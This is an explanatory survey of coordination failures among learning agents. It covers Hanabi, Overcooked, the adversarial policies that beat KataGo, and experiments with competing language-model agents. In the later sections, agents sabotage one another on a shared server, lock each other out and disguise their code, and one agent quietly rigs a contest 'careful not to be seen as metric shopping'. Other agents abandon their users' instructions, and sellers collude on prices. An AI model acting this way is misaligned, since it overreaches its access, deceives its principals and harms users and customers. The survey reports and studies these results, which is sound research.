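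The harm can be large in traffic games with very many drivers. Piliouras and colleagues analyse games in which the delay on a road grows as the p-th power of its share of the traffic. If drivers split evenly between two identical roads, each suffers a delay of (1/2)^p. If they all respond to yesterday's delays by crowding onto the road that was empty, each suffers a delay of 1, and the next day they all switch back. The delay is then 2^p times the best possible, or sixteen times for p = 4. By comparison, the average delay in even the worst equilibrium on any network with p = 4 is only about 2.2 times the optimum. Standard proofs that drivers settle down avoid the swings by scaling adjustments to the worst congestion that could occur, which makes them so small that drivers barely react to the delays they actually meet. With ordinary learning rates, drivers do react to those delays, and the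 swings can continue indefinitely, leaving every driver worse off than under an even split.

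## Experiments with reinforcement learners that meet unfamiliar partners and rivals

Agents from separate training runs can settle on different equilibria, but game theory does not predict how much they lose when they meet. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published an early measurement in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained pairs of agents in simple grid games, then swapped the partners and recorded how far the scores fell.

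### Overfitting to a partner

In one of the games, laser tag, two agents move around a small map and can fire beams of light. Each sees 17 squares ahead, ten to either side and two behind. An agent that hits the other twice earns a point, and the agent that was hit jumps to a new starting position. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Both agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each treats the other as part of its environment.

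The researchers repeated the whole training several times and changed only the random seed. They then put the results in a joint policy correlation matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the total score of both agents, averaged over 100 episodes, when the first agent comes from run i and the second from run j. Agents on the diagonal trained together, and all other pairs are strangers. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of everything else, the proportional loss is

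R = (D − O) / D

On the smallest map D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so R = (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342. Agents scored 34.2 per cent less with a stranger than with their training partner, although the stranger had learned the same game on the same map with the same algorithm. On two larger maps the reported losses were 62.5 and 71.7 per cent. Both agents can see almost all of the smallest map. On the larger maps they see less, and probably rely more on how their training partner behaved out of sight.

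Laser tag is competitive but not zero-sum, because an agent that is hit loses time but no points. The total score is therefore the number of successful tags. On the largest map, agents that had trained together made about 20 tags per episode, while strangers made fewer than six. Because R adds up both agents' scores, it shows that the average agent does worse among strangers, but not that both agents lose in every pairing, which misadjustment requires.

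In a second game, the agents collected apples that grew back at a fixed rate, and the loss was only 0.3 per cent. In a third, each agent earned a point when both had reached their destinations, and the loss was 2.2 per cent. Lanctot and colleagues say the losses were smaller because these tasks need little coordination. An agent can pick an apple or walk to its destination in much the same way whoever the other agent is, whereas tagging depends on where the other agent goes.

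Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern in a cooking game. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, they put up to five agents in a kitchen and replaced some of them with strangers. In a layout where the cooks could work independently, agents trained by plain self-play did best however many strangers joined them. Averaged over layouts, training with outsiders helped in five-agent kitchens only when at least three of the five were strangers. The harm from a mismatch therefore depends on the task as well as the training, and the same learning algorithm could show almost no loss in one task and a severe loss in another.

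### Training against a mixture of policies

An agent that has only ever met one partner has no reason to prepare for others. Lanctot and colleagues therefore trained each new policy against a changing mixture of earlier ones. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random.
2. A simulation plays the available policies against each other and records the average scores in a table.
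3. A solver uses the table to give each policy a probability. It keeps every probability above a small minimum, so no policy disappears from the mixture.
4. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning, against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
5. The new policies join the collection, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The opponents in step 4 do not learn while the new policy trains, so the learner faces a Markov decision process, the kind of stable environment that the proofs for single learners assume. The learner also cannot rely on any one opponent's habits, because a different opponent may appear in the next episode.

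Several older methods are special cases that differ only in the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a chain of best responses, each tuned to the previous one. Equal weight on all earlier policies gives a form of fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the table as the mixture gives double oracle, but its policies can overfit to that equilibrium when the game is not zero-sum. The minimum probability in step 3 is meant to prevent this overfitting.

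Training one policy after another is slow, so the laser tag experiments used a version that trained ten levels in parallel, with the levels periodically exchanging copies of their policies. The table compares this version with the original independent learners.

| Task | Independent: own partner | Independent: stranger | Loss | Mixture: own partner | Mixture: stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
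| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Apple gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

The losses are as Lanctot and colleagues report them. For the middle map, calculating them from the mean scores listed beside them gives different figures, 60.7 and 13.1 per cent. The improvement is large on either calculation.

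Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels, 15.6 with five and 15.0 with ten. But on two of the three laser tag maps, the agents scored slightly less with their own partners than the independent learners had. In the task of reaching destinations, where strangers had hardly been a problem, mixture training cut the score with strangers from about 106 to 91. A developer who doesn't know whether a task needs coordination may therefore use the method and get lower scores with no added protection.

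The unfamiliar agents in these tests had also gone through mixture training, so the figures apply when every developer adopts the method. They may not hold for a firm that adopts it alone.

Training with more partners does not always help either. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Bob may guess the number, for +1 or −1, or pass for 0, and then learns the answer. Each Alice uses a code she learned in her own training. A Bob who kept track would know any one-to-one code after seeing three different numbers. But as the researchers added more Alices to the pool used to train a single Bob, he increasingly settled on one compromise policy and adapted poorly to the Alice he was playing with.

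The remedy was to sort the partners into groups by how well they scored with one another, train a specialist for each group, and have the agent infer during play which group a new partner resembles. This agent did about as well as the single Bob when the pool of partners was small and better when it was large. The method still depends on the pool containing a partner similar to the new one, and a firm that trains its system in private can only guess what its rivals are building.

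### Removing arbitrary conventions

Other-Play works by discouraging private conventions from forming, rather than by collecting many partners. It addresses zero-shot coordination, where developers may agree on a general training method beforehand but not on the policies it produces.

The method uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of renaming its parts that leave the rules and scores unchanged. During training it shuffles the names separately for each player. If J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ the two players' policies and φ a random renaming, the training maximises the average of

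J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all renamings. In the game of ten levers, shuffling removes any way to agree on one of the nine equal levers, but the tenth keeps its identity, so Other-Play learns to pull it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves that if one developer uses the method, the other's best choice is to use it too, provided that the two share a single score and have no labels to coordinate on.

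Its main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colour or rank from a limited supply and try to build five stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them. They trained twelve models with each method, varying the network and the random seed.

| Training method | With own partner | With models from other runs |
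|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost the same with their own partners, but their scores with unfamiliar partners range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one failed pairing of self-play models, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". The card-prediction task, in which an agent also learns to judge whether a card is playable, helped because it tied the agents' behaviour more closely to the actual cards.

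The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but paired comparisons on the same shuffled decks clearly favoured the Other-Play agent, which did better 15 times, worse three times and equally well twice.

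Other-Play requires a game's symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* replaces the given list with learned transformations, including some that go beyond renaming. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* uses no symmetries. It trains a series of agents, each responding to the one a level below, and gets competitive results by training all levels at the same time. The Other-Play paper had also tested this kind of hierarchy, but its five-level version scored only 2.04 with unfamiliar partners.

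Agents that have been kept from learning arbitrary conventions still need a way to coordinate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play shuffles the cards' colours and positions, which stops agents from learning "always take the green one" but leaves nothing to distinguish one card from another. The researchers let each agent see which part of the scene its partner's network was attending to, much as people follow each other's gaze. This gave the highest scores with unfamiliar partners in all three games tested. Rivals, however, would have to agree to show each other what their systems were attending to, and where their interests differed, each would have a reason to send a misleading signal.

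Agents trained by the same method can coordinate well with each other but fail with other agents. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested Hanabi agents from a recent method that rewards random behaviour during training. Out of a possible 25, these agents averaged 24.48 with the partners they trained with and 24.43 with agents from separate runs. With a program that follows the conventions of human players, they averaged 4.41. Most of the experiments above pair agents from different runs of one method, so the losses they measured may well be smaller than those between rival firms' systems, which seldom share a method.

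### Policies written by coding agents

Chirra and colleagues also found that general-purpose language models could overcome much of the problem without a special training method. They gave a model the rules of a game, tools for writing and running code, and two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The model wrote a program, ran it against itself, and revised it, but had no independently written partners to test it with. The finished program played without the model's help.

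Each model did this six times, in fresh sessions with differently worded instructions, and the researchers paired the resulting programs. Most of the tests used Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. In the layout Demo Cook Simple, only one cook sees the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the first cook's actions. In Test-time Wide, the cooks have to form a convention during the game.

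| Method | Demo Cook Simple: own partner | Stranger | Test-time Wide: own partner | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 175 | −11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 198 | 191 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 200 | 196 | 231 | 218 |

By Lanctot and colleagues' formula, the loss in Demo Cook Simple is 79 per cent for self-play and 3.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The best earlier method, a variant of self-play, scored 112 with unfamiliar partners in that game. The programs also cooperated across companies. Pairs that combined GPT-6 Astra's programs with Claude Fable 5.1's did better than any other pairing of different models. In Yokai, a memory card game, both models' programs outscored a small sample of human pairs.

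The programs do not learn during play, but they record what has happened. Their routines signal an intention, check whether the partner has departed from the expected pattern, and set up a new one if so. Some of the preparation also resembled mixture training on a small scale, as when Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners to test its program against.

Memory of the benchmark is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six published layouts, and although the Claude models named all six, no model could reconstruct one exactly. The programs also remained compatible in two layouts the researchers invented, where ordinary self-play fell from 90 to 31 and from 80 to 36. More general shared knowledge may contribute, since the models have learned from a great deal of human writing, and two players with the same idea of what a sensible partner would do have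 less to agree on.

Slightly older models did much worse in simpler games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which doesn't affect the score, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the score by 5. A shared code would earn 10. Strangers who choose their codes by chance average 0, while removing the wall always earns 5.

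Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" after noting that the choice was arbitrary, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each described its reading as the usual or natural one. Models that wrote programs often relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) before "Katze" (cat) in German.

These programs came from a single attempt, without testing or revision. When Chirra and colleagues removed their revision stage, the programs no longer scored consistently well with strangers. Better models also account for some of the improvement, but the gains have been uneven. Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

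The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score with their own partner, the more capable models scored higher and also showed a larger gap between their scores with partners and with strangers. Greater capability thus helps developers get whichever kind of policy they ask for. A firm that rewards its coding agent only for results in its own simulator would be encouraging conventions that outside agents don't share.

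Shared written guidance can recover some of the points that agents lose with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 when paired with a program that follows human conventions. After the model read a description of those conventions, its programs scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the human-convention program scores when paired with itself. Hayler and colleagues tried a more general text that told agents to avoid any convention that could be replaced by an equivalent one. It helped models that chose each move directly more than those that wrote programs, and it sometimes made agents too cautious to form a useful convention during play.

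All of these games are fully cooperative, so a policy loses nothing by giving way to its partner. A program that detects a clash and switches to the partner's pattern works well in a kitchen, but in a negotiation the other side could take advantage of it every time.

### Different ideas of a fair split

Stastny and colleagues tested agents that were trained to cooperate but had learned different standards for what counts as cooperation. One of their learning methods, a form of tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of the common good and a punishment policy that lowers the other player's reward. The agent cooperates until it detects a departure from the cooperative policy, then punishes the other player for a while.

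In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents generally still cooperated with each other. In the repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky, they often failed to cooperate because some training runs had settled on one composer and some on the other, although either choice worked well for agents that had trained together.

In a grid game with two kinds of coin, a disagreement over whether to count inequality can lead one player to punish the other. Both players must step on a shared coin together to collect it, while only one of them can collect a private coin. Always taking the shared coin gives the largest total reward but favours one player. A rule that also counts inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a private coin as compensation. An agent trained for the largest total treats this as cheating and punishes the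 other player.

The researchers scored each pairing from 0 (complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result under either rule). Separately trained agents that both aimed for the largest total scored 0.82. When an agent with that aim was paired with one that also took inequality into account, the score was 0.12. When the two players swapped rules, the score was 0.92, presumably because the player entitled to compensation never claimed any. How badly two ideas of fairness clash can therefore depend on which player holds which.

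Every agent in these experiments knew the other's rewards exactly, so the failures did not come from ignorance of what the other side wanted. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about bargaining between parties who can see all the payoffs. Competing firms rarely know each other's payoffs exactly, and they have reasons to conceal their own.

To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable rules instead of a single one. When such an agent sees the other player following a different rule, it picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that no rule on the list explains. In the worst pairing above, letting the second player accept either rule raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In the repeated composer game, coordination failed only when the two players' lists had no rule in common.

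However, a flexible agent that accepts two rules ends up following the other side's favourite whenever the other side accepts only one. Each developer therefore gains by keeping its agent's list of accepted rules short, as long as the rival's list is long. If both lists are short, the agents fail, so the developers' choice of list is itself a game of Chicken.

No design removes this problem entirely. In the composers example, both choosing Bach pays 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and both choosing Stravinsky pays 2 each. If player 2 holds to Stravinsky, player 1 can earn at most 2, by also choosing Stravinsky, and if player 1 holds to Bach, player 2 can earn at most 1. When both insist, they therefore get at most 2 and 1, and in practice they get nothing. Stastny and colleagues show that a policy that does better than this kind of limit against stubborn partners cannot also be part of an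 equilibrium, so some opponent can exploit it.

### Opponents trained to exploit one program

In zero-sum games the danger is exploitation. Idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium policy, which is safe against any opponent, but experiments must show whether real programs get close enough. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes how Gleave and others in 2020 trained opponents specifically to beat simulated humanoids that had learned a two-player contest through self-play. An opponent could often win by prompting small changes in its victim's movements. But the humanoids performed below human level, so they might have lost only because they lacked skill.

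Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. Their attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This training produced an approximate best response to that copy of KataGo.

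The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing while KataGo was behind under the rules used for computer play. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

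KataGo lost less often when it looked further ahead, but it still lost most games. It lost 97.3 per cent of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays far better than the best human players. It lost 36 of 50 when it examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

The attacker played Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it. Its policy worked against KataGo but almost no other opponent, so a ranking by general strength would have predicted the wrong winner. A Go expert on the team learned the ring trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a leading KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

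These defeats show that excellent results against familiar opponents can hide a severe weakness against an unfamiliar one, even in the kind of game where theory offers the most protection. That protection applies only to exact equilibrium policies, and Go has too many positions for anyone to compute one. Self-play removes the weaknesses that a program's own copies happen to exploit, but a copy that misjudges rings in the same way is unlikely to expose the error. None of the defeats is a case of mutual misadjustment, because KataGo's loss was the attacker's gain and the attacker's policy fitted its opponent extremely well.

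The win rates also don't measure how often an ordinary rival would exploit such a weakness by accident. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before. Finding it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, plus unlimited access to its network. A rival could still exploit a weakness by accident, since the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. In a mixed-motive setting, a rival with no hostile aim could trigger the same kind of misjudgement, and both sides might end up worse off.

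KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against that version with a deeper search. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions and two other defences, training a fresh attacker against each.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
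|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Luring the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
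| A new program with a different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks require more computation or succeed less reliably. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games when the program examined 4,096 positions, even after much more training. The many strong Go programs that shared the weakness also shared a type of network that handles the board in small local patches, which seemed a likely cause. However, the new program in the last row was vulnerable too, although it used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Self-play itself therefore remains a leading possible cause.

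In the alternating rounds, each new defender soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it trained on, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. The next attacker then beat it by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. In each of these contests, the defender was frozen and did not learn during play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender that kept updating might respond in time, although both sides would then be learning, which can be unstable. Human players barely notice the differences between the rings, and a beginner who has had the trick explained once can defend against all of them.

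## Experiments with competing language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, that works through a task step by step. It can read messages and ask another agent what it is doing, so two agents that misjudge each other can find out before they do much harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether agents communicate in this way in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

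### Three agents and one server

Behaviour seen in real use led Anthropic to run an experiment with competing agents. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. Each agent was told to port a Python server program on a fourth machine to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs with each model.

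The three agents had incompatible instructions, so any agent that installed its own version got in the way of the other two. Agents of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, rather than just following different instructions. They locked one another out of the server, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

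Once one agent had struck back, the belief in a hostile opponent became correct. An agent that finds its account disabled has good evidence of an attack, but it cannot tell from that evidence that the attacker acted on a misunderstanding. One agent's mistake could therefore give the other two a real reason to fight.

The situation resembles a three-player game of Chicken. Each agent does best if the others give way, but all three fail if they fight until the server is unusable. An agent running on the model Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access and called the idea "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that option against an endless fight that would leave the server useless to everyone.

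Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all agreed to stop or on a way to settle the matter
- not at all within the four hours

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98 per cent) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

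The unsettled runs are the clearest cases of mutual misadjustment, because no agent completed its task and all three kept damaging one another's work. Runs that ended by force are harder to classify, because the winner achieved its goal, like a driver who presses on while the other yields, but the fight may have harmed all three in some way. The share of runs that ended by force therefore does not measure how often the agents misadjusted.

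In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile purpose. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs they held a contest instead, and the language whose version ran best won. A contest that all three can observe settles who gives way, like the coin toss in Chicken. In one run the contest was slightly biased, because the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave way, abandoning what their users had told them to do.

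That is probably a good result within one company. If the three users had been rival firms, two of them would have discovered that their agents had bargained away their instructions. Rivals also have no shared manager to appeal to, so they lack the simplest way to resolve the conflict.

The experiment gave the agents administrator rights on a shared machine. Competing firms seldom give each other's software such rights, so their agents would have fewer means of sabotage. The researchers chose instructions that could not all be carried out, so the results don't show how often such clashes arise in practice. The agents were also copies of one model, which may have made truces easier to reach, since each could predict how the others would reason.

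### When every agent reacts alike

Copies of a model tend to make the same choices even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set topic, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could talk to each other throughout to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

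Identical choices do harm when an action is useful only if few others take it. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a shared system with limited capacity. An agent that sent requests more often than the rest got more of its jobs accepted. All the agents saw this and, with no other way to coordinate, wrote programs that sent 30 requests a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or one accepted job per 20,500 requests. If every agent had sent requests a thousandth as often, each would have had about the same chance relative to the others, and the system would have had far less traffic to handle.

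Anthropic's agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Suppose, for example, that two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. A player who has been cooperating can gain 2 by defecting one round before the other does. If both try this in the same round, each expects 5 but gets 1.

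Whether this mutual defection was misadjustment depends on whether the players knew which round was the last. If they did, defecting throughout was the only equilibrium, and the incentives explain the result. If the end was uncertain, continued cooperation can also have been an equilibrium, and players who all defected at once misjudged one another.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, separated games in which similarity between players helps from those in which it hurts. They tested 13 models in single-round games without communication. Each agent saw the payoffs, knew that the other player was a copy of itself, and was told to maximise its own reward. The researchers scored each pair's combined payoff from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 set at the least rewarding equilibrium in which both players follow the same policy.

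Copies of the same model did well in games that reward making the same choice. In one such game, two players get 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, the players randomise independently and each averages 1.2. Two copies that both default to A get 3 and 2.

The hardest games were those in which the players had to choose differently. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst outcome. A little algebra shows why likeness is a handicap here. If two copies each choose A with probability p, they differ with probability

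2p(1 − p)

which is never more than one half. A copy that always gives the same answer never differs from its twin. Only something that distinguishes the players, such as a number or a role, lets them do better than a coin toss.

In Chicken the effect is milder. With the payoffs from the first section, two copies that each press on with probability p average 2(1 − p²) each, so they do best by always yielding, which gets them 2 each. Even so, most of the smaller models scored near zero, while the two large commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored well. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in four.

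Sinishaw and colleagues divided four to six agents into two teams. When each agent had three possible actions, nearly every model scored below zero in nearly every type of game. The tests covered only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

Rival firms can easily end up using copies of the same model, because many businesses rent their models from a few developers. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, that when circumstances lead one copy to misbehave, others in the same circumstances are likely to do the same,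 so the model that monitors them should ideally come from a different family.

### Sellers that match prices

Agents can also benefit greatly from being alike. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand competition, a game in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the game lasts a single round, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

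The agents began to collude almost at once when they had a private message channel. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers then removed every direct channel and left only a public board of current prices, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny.

A public board is enough to keep prices high without messages between sellers, because it exposes anyone who undercuts. Suppose four sellers share 100 customers at a price of 15. Each sells 25 units at a margin of 5 and earns 125 a round. A seller that drops to 14.99 takes all the customers and earns 499 that round, but if the others respond by selling at cost from then on, no one makes a profit again. The seller would have earned 500 in four rounds at the old price, so a seller that expects this response leaves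 its price alone.

Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers with the same costs also match prices when they compete fiercely. Fierce competition brings the shared price near 10, while collusion keeps it higher. Anthropic judged that its agents were colluding in both versions of the game.

This is collusion rather than mutual misadjustment, because the sellers' responses fit one another and all the sellers gain. The agents on the server lacked this kind of coordination.

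Other simulated markets produced cartels. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, agents bid in eight-round auctions with an optional message channel. With every model tested, the agents used the channel to agree on price floors and enforce them, although nothing in their instructions suggested it.

Agreements between models from different developers have been less reliable. Andon Labs, a company that tests models in simulated businesses, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 run competing vending machines. According to an account by the news site TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take most of the customers.

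According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke such agreements most often, 11 times across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It once noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

A broken cartel is not a clear case of misadjustment either. Sol's price was an excellent response to rivals who kept to $2.15, and only the rivals lost. If all three undercut each other in turn, they would earn less than under the agreement. But this would happen for the same reason as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their customers would benefit.

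### A town where prices hardly moved

Agents can also fail by responding too little. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those that owned businesses could set prices and wages. The simulation accounted for every rupee.

The researchers compared runs in which six tourists arrived per simulated hour with runs in which one arrived every two hours. Businesses in the busier runs took in 4.62 times as much money. About one and a half times as many businesses made any sales, and each of those earned about three times as much. Wages were 3 per cent higher, a difference that chance could explain, and owners changed about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 menu prices in either case. Total wages were 90 per cent of business revenue in the quieter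 runs and 20 per cent in the busier ones.

In a textbook market, owners facing such crowds would raise prices and compete for staff by raising pay, but these owners seldom tried. In a typical run, only about 18 of the agents' roughly 28,000 actions set a price. The simulation also made the starting menus sticky by design, and Regmi and colleagues did not separate the effect of that design from the agents' own behavior.

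Households showed the same inertia. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7 per cent of the money almost two simulated weeks later. Human households are estimated to spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. The agents also kept inviting each other to talk although more than nine in ten invitations failed, most often because of a limit on simultaneous conversations. They received the same clear error message thousands of times without detectably changing their behaviour.

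These results don't establish mutual misadjustment, since the owners gained from the tourists and the workers did not measurably lose. They do call into question the assumption, behind much of the theory, that players adjust towards whatever benefits them. Claude agents in the pricing game matched rivals to the penny, but price was their main decision. In the town, setting prices was one of 19 kinds of action, and the owners were under no pressure to do it. The two models that ran the town were also fairly small, and replacing one with the other changed every outcome the researchers measured. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy.

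*Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents and payoffs the same and changed only how buyers and sellers traded: through posted prices, standing offers, one simultaneous clearing of all bids, or bargaining in pairs. These changes shifted the results by amounts comparable to large differences between model families. Pairs that bargained agreed on prices close to the competitive level but left many profitable trades undone. If a buyer who would pay 70 and a seller who would accept 40 fail to make a deal, they lose a joint gain of 30, which fits the definition of misadjustment. A firm might therefore reduce misadjustment by trading on a different kind of market, without using a better model.

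### Whether better models will cure the problem

The truces are the best evidence that progress in models will reduce misadjustment. Within a few model generations, Claude agents went from mostly fighting to almost always settling. Other results also support this. In one of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, combined, favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. Newer models were also better at noticing when one of several sources was lying. In the cooperative games described in the previous section, recent models wrote programs that worked well with unfamiliar partners.

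Yet Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence, or from making each agent well behaved on its own. Its Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, and in some runs they reversed a victory they had already won. A more capable agent can take forceful action sooner, so the outcome depends more on its judgement at that moment. All the models understood in the abstract that other parties have their own incentives, but Anthropic thinks they were not disposed to act on this without prompting.

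A second experiment shows that agents can score well without coordinating. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but the changes often conflicted and few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and got its changes accepted. Keeping to separate files works when there is enough separate work for each agent, but a similar approach doesn't help two sellers who want the same customer.

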